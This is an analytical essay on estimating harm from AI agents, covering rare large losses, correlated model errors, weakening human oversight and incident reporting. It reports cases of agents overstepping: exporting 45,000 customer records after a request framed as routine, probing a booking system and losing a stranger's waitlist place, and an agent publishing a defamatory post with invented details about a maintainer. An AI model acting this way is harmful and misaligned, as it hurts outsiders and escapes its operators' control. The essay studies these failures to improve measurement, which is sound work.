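Average rates can mislead too, because the people who delegate most may check least. Suppose half of the 10 million users give their agents 2 tasks a week and catch 89% of harmful actions, while the other half give 38 tasks and catch 13.6%. The average user still gives 20 tasks, and the average catch rate is about 51%. Putting those averages into the formula gives about 9,700 uncaught actions a week. The true number is about 16,500, because 95% of the tasks come from the users who catch only 13.6% of harmful actions.

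### A few very large losses

The formula counts a lost draft and a lost company database as one harmful action each. Suppose 999 of 1,000 harmful actions cost $20 each to fix and the other costs $1 million. That one loss makes up 98% of the total cost. Suppose better agents then prevent half of the small losses, but people trust them with more important work, which leads to a second $1 million loss. The total cost would almost double even though the number of harmful actions would fall by nearly half.

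A small study can also easily miss rare losses. If a loss occurs in one of every 1,000 harmful actions, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 such actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They define agents broadly enough to include many chatbots, but classed 242 of the incidents as involving high autonomy. In one of those, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The agent didn't need approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. The formula would count this export as one harmful action, though it affected thousands of people.

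### People who never agreed to the agent's use

Those customers hadn't chosen to use the agent. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a gym member was also harmed by someone else's agent. The member lost a place on a waitlist because the agent was testing what it could do with the booking system, and the agent couldn't restore the place.

A better-documented case began in February 2026, when an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires a person who understands each change. Shambaugh had written up the task as practice for new programmers, and Willison (2026) notes that it was labelled "Good first issue".

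The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI had fabricated them.

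The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator claimed to have given "five to ten word replies with min supervision", and had usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported comments. The agent's standing instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

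Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Even if the operator directed the agent, Shambaugh had no say in it.

The operator had taken one sensible precaution, running the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. That protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh. An approval prompt would also have gone to the operator, who had told the agent not to ask. Shambaugh couldn't stop the agent himself, because it ran on software that anyone can install and he didn't know whose computer it was on.

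A catch rate based on what supervisors notice or object to can miss harm to outsiders. A supervisor who loses a syllabus has a reason to look for it, but one whose agent insults a stranger may never find out. Harm to outsiders may stay uncommon if agents mostly work on their users' own files, but it will probably grow as more agents send messages, make bookings and publish things.

### One flaw, many users

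The formula gives an average, but the amount of harm can vary widely from week to week. If failures happened independently, the weekly total would rarely differ from the average of 20,000 by more than about 300. But if a faulty update made one task in 100 go wrong, the 200 million tasks in a week would produce 2 million harmful actions, as many as normally occur in nearly two years. A support desk or data-recovery firm that could handle the usual number would be unable to handle that many.

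Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. The faulty login check that exposed students' accounts in one Lovable app was in more than 170 apps in all, according to Wang and colleagues. The tool had supplied the same faulty code each time, so their builders didn't each have to make a separate mistake.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) simulated 18,000 jobs in which one agent handed work to another, to test whether agents fail together. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 36.3% of the jobs, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's failures. But the link between their failures weakened when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model seems to explain part of it. Using a model from a different company did not weaken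 the link further.

Even models from different companies share some errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2% of the total. That is more than twice the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, although 17 is a small number to rely on.

Different models also often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining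 ones could be shared by several products.

Shared errors also weaken automated review, because the reviewing model may miss the same thing as the agent. If two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose an agent and the model reviewing its work are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%. A company that assumed independence would underestimate the failures its reviewer missed by nearly three quarters.

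Using a reviewer from another model family may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

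Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, not from agents sending emails or deleting files. It makes simultaneous accidents plausible but doesn't show how often they will happen.

### Do better agents reduce the harm?

The optimists can point to a change in what people complain about online. Mittal and colleagues sorted Reddit posts by kind of failure, and the share about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31.4% in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026. This group includes agents that ignored an explicit instruction, departed from an approved plan or planned work nobody had asked for.

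The falling share of reported failures that involve instructions fits the common impression that newer agents follow instructions better, but it doesn't show that these failures became less frequent. Suppose users reported 100 failures in the first month, 31 of them about instructions, and 300 in the last month, 63 of them about instructions. The share would have dropped from 31% to 21% while the number of instruction failures reported doubled. If people had also given agents ten times as many tasks, such reports per task would have fallen by about 80%. The published shares therefore can't show whether the number of instruction failures, or the risk per task, rose or fell.

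A type of complaint can also shrink as a share of the total just because other types increase. Over the same period, a growing proportion of complaints concerned agents that ran without making progress, used too many resources or stopped too early. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to better instruction-following by delegating larger jobs, which give an agent more opportunity to waste time and money. If so, the larger jobs may well be worth it to users, but better agents reduce failures less than they would if users kept delegating the same jobs.

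Reddit complaints are also a poor guide to what users experience. Mittal and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of their 73 survey participants had experienced it. Asking participants to recall failures wasn't much better. When asked for an example of an agent failing to meet expectations, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said it had happened to them.

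### When reliable agents make worse supervisors

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why improving a machine can leave its operator less able to handle a failure. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill and attention matter most.

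In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip the system was on for 37 minutes, and despite repeated warnings he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the highway. One crash can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, but months without trouble could plausibly have made the warnings seem unimportant.

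Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies linking the use of automation to weaker skills, less vigilance and overreliance on its suggestions. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. These findings make the argument plausible, but writing an essay with AI is a different task from stopping an agent before it deletes something.

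The claim that months of supervising agents make people worse at it is an inference. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure how many harmful actions the same people caught before and after those months, and compare them with people who hadn't used agents. Mitchell and colleagues also infer a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve poor work, companies train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve. They don't report having observed this loop.

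One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that search engines return results for the user to evaluate, whereas agents take actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because builders can change the safeguards quickly too.

The formula helps show when the harm from lost attention would outweigh the benefit of better agents. Suppose people catch 60% of harmful actions, so 40% get through. If a new agent causes half as many harmful actions, people's catch rate could fall to 20% before uncaught harm returned to its old level. But if people catch only 13.6% now, uncaught harm would rise by just 16% if they stopped checking completely, and a modest improvement in the agent would offset that. Loss of attention therefore matters most when people currently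 check well, as when an accountant reviews an agent's accounts. It matters less for a novice clicking through technical prompts, who gives them little attention already.

Loss of skill could still matter there, because somebody has to repair the damage. A company whose staff had forgotten how to rebuild its bookings by hand would have suffered more than PocketOS's clients did.

### What incident data would settle the trend

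Today's incident databases can't show whether total harm is rising. They depend on news coverage and volunteers. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two databases, 20 from one and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. Neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed.

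Recording those details would help explain accidents, but measuring a trend also requires the number of tasks, which only builders and large deployers have. They could publish it quarterly, broken down by type of task and by how much the agent could do without approval. Independent auditors could then compare the files, messages and payments before and after each task in a random sample of finished tasks. They would find harm that the user never noticed, as well as harm that someone caught in time.

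If one task in 10,000 causes harm, the auditors would need to sample about 480,000 tasks in each period to tell whether that rate had halved, according to the rule of thumb for the training trial. People couldn't examine that many, so software would have to flag suspicious changes for them to check. The auditors would also need to examine some unflagged tasks to estimate what the software had missed.

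Even a sample that size would contain few very large losses, so companies would have to report each one separately, with its cost and the model and version involved. Several reports about the same version within a few days would suggest a shared flaw. Outsiders would also need their own way to report harm, and agents would need to carry an identifier so that someone in Shambaugh's position could find and contact whoever runs them.
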